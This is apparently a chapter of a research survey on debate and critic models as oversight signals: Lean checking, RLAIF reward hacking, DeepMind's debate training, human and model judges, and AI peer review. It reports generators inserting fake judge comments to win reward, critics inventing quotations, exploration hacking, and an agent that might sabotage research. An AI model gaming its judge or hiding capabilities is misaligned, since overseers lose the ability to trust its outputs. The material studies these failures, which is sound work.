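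Lean also checks only the statement it is given. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that a formal check can't settle whether that was the right statement to prove. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone forgot this when writing a theorem, it could pass every check and still not mean what they intended. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original question, but this usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

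### Checking in the mathematics systems of 2026

On September 8, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The proof resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Quanta Magazine reports that checking it in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in it. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had made on the subject. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects.

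OpenAI published its formal proof along with a written one. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that anyone can run the check, so readers don't have to take the company's word for the mathematics. They don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof either, so the check gives them more than a language model's approval could.

The final Lean check confirmed the proof, but the timing gives no reason to think that it guided the agents to it. In OpenAI's account, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Kim and Lee's solver and translator similarly split the work into finding a solution and putting it into checkable form.

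An earlier announcement gave outsiders less information. In February 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had produced a formal proof of a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured. On Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for users of Lean, one participant said that OpenAI hadn't explained what the formal proof was or which language it was in. Another suspected that a Lean version would need much more than Lean's existing mathematical library contains. The accompanying paper reported that the solution had passed a check by hand and several tests against known properties such a formula should have.

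Neither disclosure shows how much criticism helped the models while they were working. On Navier–Stokes, the agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Many of those messages may have been objections to one another's arguments, but the total doesn't indicate how many were, or whether any changed the proof.

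## Debate as a training signal where there is no answer key (2024 to 2026)

*Critique-RL* and *RefCritic* trained their critics with an answer key, and DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier started from mathematicians' scores. Many tasks have neither an answer key nor expert scores. Nobody can write an answer key for whether a literature review is fair or a program will be easy to maintain, and people can't read every attempt when a single attempt may be millions of tokens long. Developers can instead have another language model score the attempts and use its scores as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

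The generator then learns whatever raises the judge's score. Suppose a judge reads each of two solutions eight times, and the reward is the share of readings that end in approval. A correct but terse solution gets five approvals, for a reward of 0.625, and a confident wrong one gets seven, for a reward of 0.875. Training then makes the wrong solution more probable, along with the style that won the extra approvals. Over many updates, the generator can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

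Debate training, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a critic that is rewarded for persuading the judge. If the critic points out the false step and the wrong solution drops to three approvals, the correct solution has more approvals as long as it loses no more than one of its five to the critic's objections. The method therefore works only if true objections sway the judge more than false ones do.

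### Debaters with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave early evidence that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The debaters could read the short story each question was about, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one.

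The debater was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained by debating copies of itself. At each turn, it wrote two versions of its speech, and the training program continued the debate to its end from each one. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, was never given the correct answer.

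Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only to imitate existing debates. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for consultancy, where one model argues for an assigned answer unopposed. This training made the consultants more persuasive but did not improve the judge's accuracy. Debate training made the debaters quote 96% more words from the story. By the end of consultancy training, 98% of the material a consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

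The debaters' rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with a debate and 68% with one consultant. It was right 75% of the time when it read speeches from two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, so most of debate's advantage came from presenting both sides. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, the study can't show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

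### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. In the debate runs, they kept the answers out of training and used them only to measure its effects. A debate went as follows:

1. The generator reads a problem, thinks in private, and writes a solution with a final answer.
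2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, thinks in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all three texts and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. If a share r of the verdicts favor the generator, the generator's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

If six of the eight verdicts favor the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. One model plays both roles and learns from both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, which were held back from training. The generator began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the run.

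Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model, one using a judge that read the solution without a critique and the other using a final-answer reward, as in solitary training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising, but accuracy on the validation problems peaked early and then fell. With debate, accuracy peaked higher and stayed close to that peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | After the peak |
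|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy held |

Training on the true answers worked best. Debate recovered a little under half of what the judge-only method lost by comparison:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%.

Where a reliable answer key exists, this experiment therefore gives no reason to replace it with debate.

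The two-point advantage over the judge alone rests on four debate runs and three judge-only runs. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. But comparing peaks favors the judge-only method, because the researchers used the answer key to find each run's best moment, and a developer without a key wouldn't know when to stop. In practice, a method that stays at its peak is therefore more useful than one that only peaks two points higher.

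Debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy, leveling off after about 40% of the run. About half of each batch trained the model to write critiques instead of solutions, and the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by three quarters to keep the two-player training stable.

### Measuring whether the judge still recognizes right answers

A rising reward doesn't reveal reward hacking by itself, because a generator that gets better at mathematics also earns more. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

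MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and an MCC of 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

Suppose a generator solves 70 problems out of 100 both early and late in training, but learns to persuade the judge in between:

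| | Right answers accepted (TP) | Right answers rejected (FN) | Wrong answers accepted (FP) | Wrong answers rejected (TN) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 0.61 |
| Late | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 0.20 |

The judge accepts 72 answers early on and 96 later, so the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96 even though the generator solves no more problems. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 84% to 72%, but a judge that accepted everything would still be right 70% of the time. The MCC shows how close the late judge has come to accepting everything. It would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject sound solutions, so it can detect hacking by either player.

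In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate. This probably explains why accuracy held up with debate. As long as the judge's verdicts still depend on correctness, the generator can get more reward by getting better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues offer a similar explanation for debate's higher peak but say they don't know the exact mechanism.

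### What the generator and critic learned

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn to do this, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

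Persuasion also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The gap between training and validation reward was much smaller with a model judge than with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a generator can exploit the same weakness in a judge on many problems, while a mathematical technique helps with only some of them. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the generator a habit it uses everywhere.

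The critic learned to find real gaps in solutions but also to quibble over wording. Its instructions came in two versions, one to confirm correct solutions and the other to argue against every solution as strongly as it could. Late in training, it behaved the same under both and rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because its reward rose only when the judge rejected the solution.

The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote long critiques that won almost every debate, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some similar way.

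Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two members of the team, argue in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the critic doesn't have to be honest, because developers would use only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who makes the best case possible whatever the truth is. Still, they were disappointed to find bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws in the critiques, and they consider this one of the method's main weaknesses.

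The judge may limit what a better critic could achieve. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

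The judge's job was also harder because it had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. An answer may be correct even when the critic exposes a faulty step, as it was in the counterfeit coin problem, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. For the same reason, the experiment shows that debate improved final answers but not whether it made the reasoning sounder.

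### Weaker judges and instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so it relied more on what the players wrote. Hacking began sooner, and a critique alone protected the judge less well. When the generator could reply to the critique, it became nearly as accurate as it had been with the original judge and no reply. Adding a reply did not help with the original judge.

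In the weak judge's debates, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the generator replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own. The generator's first answers still improved. This supports Brown-Cohen and Kenton's view that the critic can be useful without being honest, but it gives little reason to trust the critiques.

In another test, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, but training overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a generator with normal instructions. The same happened without a critic, though debate again reached a higher peak and protected the judge better. A model that learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct than one that was only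 told to.

### How much the critic's own training matters

In parallel work that Kenton and colleagues describe, Wells and colleagues (2026) also used debate with a weaker judge to train a model on mathematics. The generator became more accurate, but the critic's exploitation of the judge got worse as training went on. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the starting model could already solve, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other on how well debate prevents hacking.

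They also leave open whether the critic has to improve during training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) examined this without training anything. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and imitated training by favoring whatever the judge scored highly. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

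(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top-scoring solution's chance of selection rises from 2% to 18%. The researchers could select critiques the same way, but favor those that lowered the judge's score.

On programming problems, favoring the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy. Adding a critic counteracted this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that didn't learn did no better than no critic, so they concluded that the critic must train alongside the generator.

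Neither result is conclusive. Arcadia Alignment's main tests used only 28 questions and debaters without private reasoning, and picking the best of ten attempts applies much weaker optimization pressure than a full training run. A fixed critic could work at first but fail once the generator has learned what the critic misses. That would be consistent with the results for the Generative Adversarial Reasoner, which gained most from a critic that kept learning.

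The effect of selection also varied by task. Debate helped more than giving the generator extra thinking tokens on programming problems and visual puzzles, but longer thinking worked better on formal proofs in Lean, where adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy.

Some open-ended tasks don't require an overall verdict on each response. *RLAC: Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic* (2025) trains a critic to name one requirement that a response probably fails, and an external validator checks only that requirement. If a report has to meet 50 requirements, a perfect critic would name one it fails whenever there is one, so a single check could replace 50. The result trains both the generator and the critic, so the critic earns no reward for alleging a failure that the validator can't confirm. This works only where quality can be broken down into requirements that can be checked one at a time.

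### When a critic helps a weak judge

Training with debate can work only if the critic improves the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. One copy of the stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2 and defended its answer. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. The consultancy baseline had no critic.

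They scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for recognizing right answers and the F1 for recognizing wrong ones. F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
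|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

On the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. This is better evidence than the higher macro-F1, which can result just from a judge accepting fewer answers. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has a macro-F1 of 0.38, while one that flips a coin has 0.49. In these pairings, the judges did not reject noticeably more right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The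 gain depended partly on the prompt. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer worse for training than rejecting a right one, because the first reinforces flawed reasoning while the second only withholds a reward. With a method such as GRPO, however, a rejected solution can get a negative advantage, so rejecting a right answer can also make the model less likely to produce that correct solution.

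Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong, and so could give the judge new information. A generation-verification gap was not enough, since all five stronger models had one but the critic didn't help in two of them.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings that did not benefit, judges often summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. But the critics in these pairings were also no better than their judges, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two explains the lack of benefit. In the successful pairings, judges that saw a critique came within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1. They could have done this either by checking the critique carefully or by adopting the critic's verdict.

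Most of the benefit came from the first critique. Removing all later speeches made no significant difference on the successful pairings, and 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. To score an answer, it may therefore be enough to give the judge the answer and one critique. Kenton and colleagues' weak judge did benefit from a reply, but their critics were trained to win and often bluffed. There may have been less for a reply to correct in Elasky and colleagues' study, because their critics were not trained to win.

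A debate over facts that the judge already knows may not help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known technologies. Debate raised the accuracy of one judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Most of the other model judges did not improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives the judge new information. The judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little to add except persuasion.

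### The argument that debate training leads to honesty

The experiments so far measure whether models answer correctly on tasks with a known solution. The larger hope is that debate can keep a model honest on work that nobody can fully check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what it would take to show this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in this paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The paper defines honesty as giving correct answers.

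The argument has four claims:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Training has taught both debaters to play almost as well as possible | Further training brings little gain, and neither model is avoiding a better strategy |
| When both play that well, the answers are seldom wrong | A proof about the debate's rules, and evidence that its judges are reliable |
| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Debates continue to check and retrain the agent as it works |
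| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | The agent works in an offline data center that the company regularly resets |

The claims build on one another. If good play leads to correct answers and training leads to good play, the trained agent should seldom be wrong. Continued training is meant to keep errors rare when the work changes. The last claim is needed because a low error rate is not enough if a single error could be disastrous.

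To rely on the claim about good play, researchers need to know that training has reached an equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better by changing its policy. Kenton and colleagues looked for something similar by pitting generators and critics from different stages of training against each other. They found that neither side consistently improved after about 40% of the run. They also saw no clear cycles in which one side regained an old advantage, a problem Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018. But the test can't rule out a much better strategy that training never tried.

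A model might avoid such a strategy on purpose. If a critic never raises a certain objection, training can't reinforce it, and developers may never learn that the critic could have raised it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

The claim that good play leads to correct answers relies on a hypothetical procedure called M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge rule on each branch. Running M would take far too much computation, but a debate between two excellent players should reach the same result by following only the most important branch. Researchers would have to prove that the debate matches M, and then show that M usually gives the correct answer.

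DeepMind's experiment falls well short of this. Even at its peak, its generator got about a quarter of the validation problems wrong, and its critic often argued dishonestly, although the sketch requires honesty to be the best strategy for both debaters. The result supports the more modest claim that an opponent can make a judge's rewards more reliable during training. Buhl and colleagues themselves don't think a strong safety argument is possible yet.

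### Objections to the argument

Arcadia Alignment's main worry about questions that are hard to verify is that models may become persuasive faster than they become accurate. This happened even in mathematics in DeepMind's judge-only runs. Debate slowed it there, but mathematical errors are often easy to point out. On a matter of taste or policy, a critic may have nothing as clear as a false equation to show the judge.

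A dishonest debater could also give an obfuscated argument, one so complicated that neither side can find the flaw. To prevent this, researchers have proposed prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is. The rules are meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy, but they work only if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true and each has a 97% chance, the whole case has a 54% chance. At 95% each, the chance falls to 36%, so a two-point error can reverse the verdict. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), trained language models with this method and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

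Some true claims are hard to defend in a short argument. A researcher who has seen dozens of similar experiments fail may correctly sense that a new one will fail too, but be unable to give a decisive reason. A debater with the same kind of knowledge could lose to an opponent with a neat but mistaken objection, especially under a 150-word limit. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem in AI research, where good judgment often comes from experience.

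False claims can also be easy to defend. A debater could use a word in one sense early on and in another sense later. If the judge reads only the final branch, each step may look valid even though the whole argument is not. Letting debaters question each other about earlier statements can expose the change in meaning, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include such questioning.

Judges' random mistakes tend to cancel out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit a consistent bias. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) therefore treats robustness to both kinds of error as part of what a safety argument must establish. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes using juries, but warns that they can amplify errors if their members share biases.

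Carro and colleagues saw signs of this when they let panels of model judges discuss a debate. In seven-member panels of the same model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and assigned personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

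## Critique between models and people (2022 to December 2026)

Most of the debate-trained systems used a model as the judge, and panels of identical model judges tended to abandon correct answers when the majority was wrong. People can also judge, with the help of a model's critique, or act as critics and look for faults that models miss.

### Early experiments with human judges

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, then asked people to look for flaws in the summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Finding more flaws doesn't always lead to a better judgment of the summary, though, since some of them may be trivial.

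OpenAI applied the same idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs. Human trainers inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the developers knew what the critic should find. Reviewers with CriticGPT's help outperformed unaided reviewers 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone but reported fewer false ones.

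Akbir Khan and colleagues, also in 2024, tested whether debates between models help people who lack information. The models argued about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

The hidden story probably explains much of this success, because a judge who hasn't read it learns something from every genuine quotation. Carro and colleagues point out that debate hasn't consistently beaten asking the judge directly when the debaters know nothing the judge doesn't. In two experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult reading questions, even though the text was hidden from them.

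### People and models judging the same debates

In their own experiment, Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no hidden text. They recruited 507 English speakers online as judges and asked them about ten technologies that few people know well. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit meant to keep the judges' attention.

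To test whether arguments could overcome a mistaken belief, the researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false general belief that made the false statement more plausible. For example, American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, but someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably think the policy concerned exploratory research.

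The table shows how often people were right at each stage. In the consultancy condition, the participant could question the single model.

| Procedure | Before the arguments | After the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | none |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | none |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
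| Debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | none |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | none |

The gain from debate was statistically significant for individual judges and for both kinds of vote. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is less reliable than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group. The people who later discussed the debate are a fairer comparison because they started at 52.0%, about the same as the consultancy group. They reached 63.0% after reading the debate, but this gain was not significant once corrected for the number of tests.

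Overall, people who had read a debate were right about 61% of the time, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to rely on for important decisions. Their more confident judgments were more reliable. The 28% of judgments in which they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, which implies that the rest were right only about 56% of the time.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something they could apply to another question. A separate group read a debate and then judged a different statement about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question under debate. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the result wasn't reliably better than chance, and given the margin of error, the groups could differ by more than ten points in either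 direction.

The model judges gained less from debate than people did, but they often judged better. Without instructions about what to believe, the five commercial models began with 85% to 93% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after the debates but still finished about 20 points ahead of the human judges. Smaller models did worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance. The study therefore gives more support for using debate to help people correct themselves than for replacing a knowledgeable model judge with a person who doesn't know the subject.

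### Judges who start with the wrong belief

To make the comparison with people closer, Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give model judges true or false general beliefs. Debate did little to correct Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% with a false belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% with a true one.

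By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy when assigned a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, and its overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy also improved significantly. But these tests may not show how models revise their own beliefs. Each judge had instructions to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been giving more weight to the first instruction.

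In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues studied how people with real convictions judged disputed factual claims about Covid-19. Some judges held mainstream views and others were sceptical of them. Overall, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The benefit was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views and about 5 for sceptics, who had more to correct.

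In that study, model judges with human-like personas were more accurate than the human judges, whereas Carro and colleagues' models with assigned beliefs were close to human accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies' instructions may have differed in how strongly they overrode the models' existing knowledge. If so, a model's performance under an assigned persona is a poor predictor of how a person with that belief would judge.

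### Groups of judges

Groups of two to four people, with a neutral coordinator, talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. In Moshman and Geil's card experiment, by contrast, groups reasoned much better than their members did alone. One likely reason for the difference is that someone who solves the card problem can demonstrate the answer to the others, while people who know little about a technology have no comparable way to prove which statement about it is true.

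Voting did better, though the researchers calculated those figures by combining answers they had already collected. The result still suggests that when judges can't demonstrate the answer to one another, combining their separate verdicts is at least as useful as asking them to agree.

The model panels gave stronger evidence against forcing agreement. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the decline came from panels where two judges had been given the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Requiring consensus also increased conformity, with judges in the minority changing their answers 54% of the time, compared with 25% when they were free to disagree.

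Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell slightly. The varied panels also had different personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the difference. Adding two models to a discussion with a person produced a small, statistically uncertain gain. The researchers had assigned one model to each statement, so the discussion was partly another round of the same debate.

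### Model reviewers of research papers

Researchers can use academic peer review to compare the faults that people and models find in work that has no answer key. Several reviewers score each submission and list its weaknesses, and many machine-learning conferences publish the reviews.

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Yuxiang Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) used 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They gathered reviews from up to eight models from different families, then followed the papers through the authors' rebuttal, a discussion among reviewers and a decision by an area chair, the senior researcher who recommends acceptance or rejection. They compared the models with the human record at each stage.

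Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another person's did, and Kimi K3 did best. But adding more models helped far less than adding more people. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. (If errors have an average correlation of 0.3, averaging eight scores reduces error only as much as averaging 2.6 independent ones.) The eight models' combined reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

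These figures measure agreement with people, and people can be wrong about what counts as a weakness. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) notes that the main count gives models no credit for faults that only models found. Human reviewers also miss many of one another's points. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an earlier study in which model feedback overlapped with human reviews about as much as human reviews overlapped with one another. The high miss rate therefore shows that eight models from different developers can all miss many of the same weaknesses that people find, but not that one person is a better critic than one model.

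Letting the models read one another's reviews did not remove their shared errors, which lasted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. The models' ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

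The choice of critics also affected the final decisions. Newsroom America reports that when nine models acting as area chairs read model-written reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. On one rejected paper, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the model reviews, but most agreed with the rejection after reading the human ones. Some of this difference is expected because the real area chairs had read those same human reviews before deciding, so the comparison can't show which set of reviews led to better science.

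### What model reviewers miss

Other comparisons suggest that people and models point out different problems. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models often criticized a paper's experiments for weak comparisons with existing methods, while people more often criticized missing analysis of computing requirements. Some models also gave higher ratings than others. For papers accepted as posters, the median human rating was 5.33, while Claude and OpenAI's model gave 6 and Gemini gave 8.

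A small example from cancer research shows how such differences can be useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of those four, a miscalculated percentage, but also found three that the person had missed. Together they found seven errors, compared with four each alone. That is too few errors to show how large the benefit usually is.

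Models can also fail to examine what they review. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that models missed errors, inflated scores and described figures they hadn't been shown. Showing them the real figures slightly raised the scores they gave and made them detect fewer errors. A fluent review is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer has checked the paper.

Authors could exploit this weakness. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers agreed with one another too much, both on individual papers and across papers. The researchers then had a language model rewrite papers. According to *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the rewriting was mostly stylistic and added no experiments, yet it raised the AI reviewers' scores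 on a random sample of 60 papers. If developers used such a score as a training reward, a generator could increase its reward by changing its style, much as the generators in Google DeepMind's experiment learned to win over a judge.

### The case for model reviewers

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews written by well-paid experts and considered unusually good by editors and authors. King and Worthington found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also list familiar problems with human review, including self-serving conduct, weak incentives, missed errors and low agreement between reviewers.

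The bioinformatician Heng Li questioned the evidence in a blog post, *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). King and Worthington used ChatGPT to compare the human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus, and Li objects that AI models think alike. King and Worthington also asked former editors which reviews they preferred, but the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but doubts that error-spotting tests resemble ordinary review in the life sciences.

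Comparisons of human and AI reviews at journals give different results depending on what the researchers measured. King and Worthington cite two. In one, covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know who had written each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because a review can be clearer and better organized than another and still raise fewer important points.

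The largest trial so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, which added one labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Li reports that authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. Their main complaints about the AI reviews were weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. Authors usually have to answer reviews point by point, but they didn't have to answer the AI's, so the trial left out much of the work that a long list of minor objections creates.

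Model critics can also help human critics write better reviews. In a randomized study at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a model commented on more than 20,000 human reviews. Li describes the feedback as helpful. Each reviewer had already formed a view of the paper before the model commented.

### Models judging their own work

A critic is less useful if it favors work like its own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work, and people graded the results. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

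This preference would matter if such a model reviewed a person's corrections, because it might reject an improvement and keep its own earlier mistake. In training, a judge with this preference could also reward a generator for writing more like the judge. A model might favor its own work because the style is familiar, in which case removing stylistic clues could help. Or the misunderstanding that caused an error might also keep the model from noticing it during review, which would call for a critic with a different understanding of the task.

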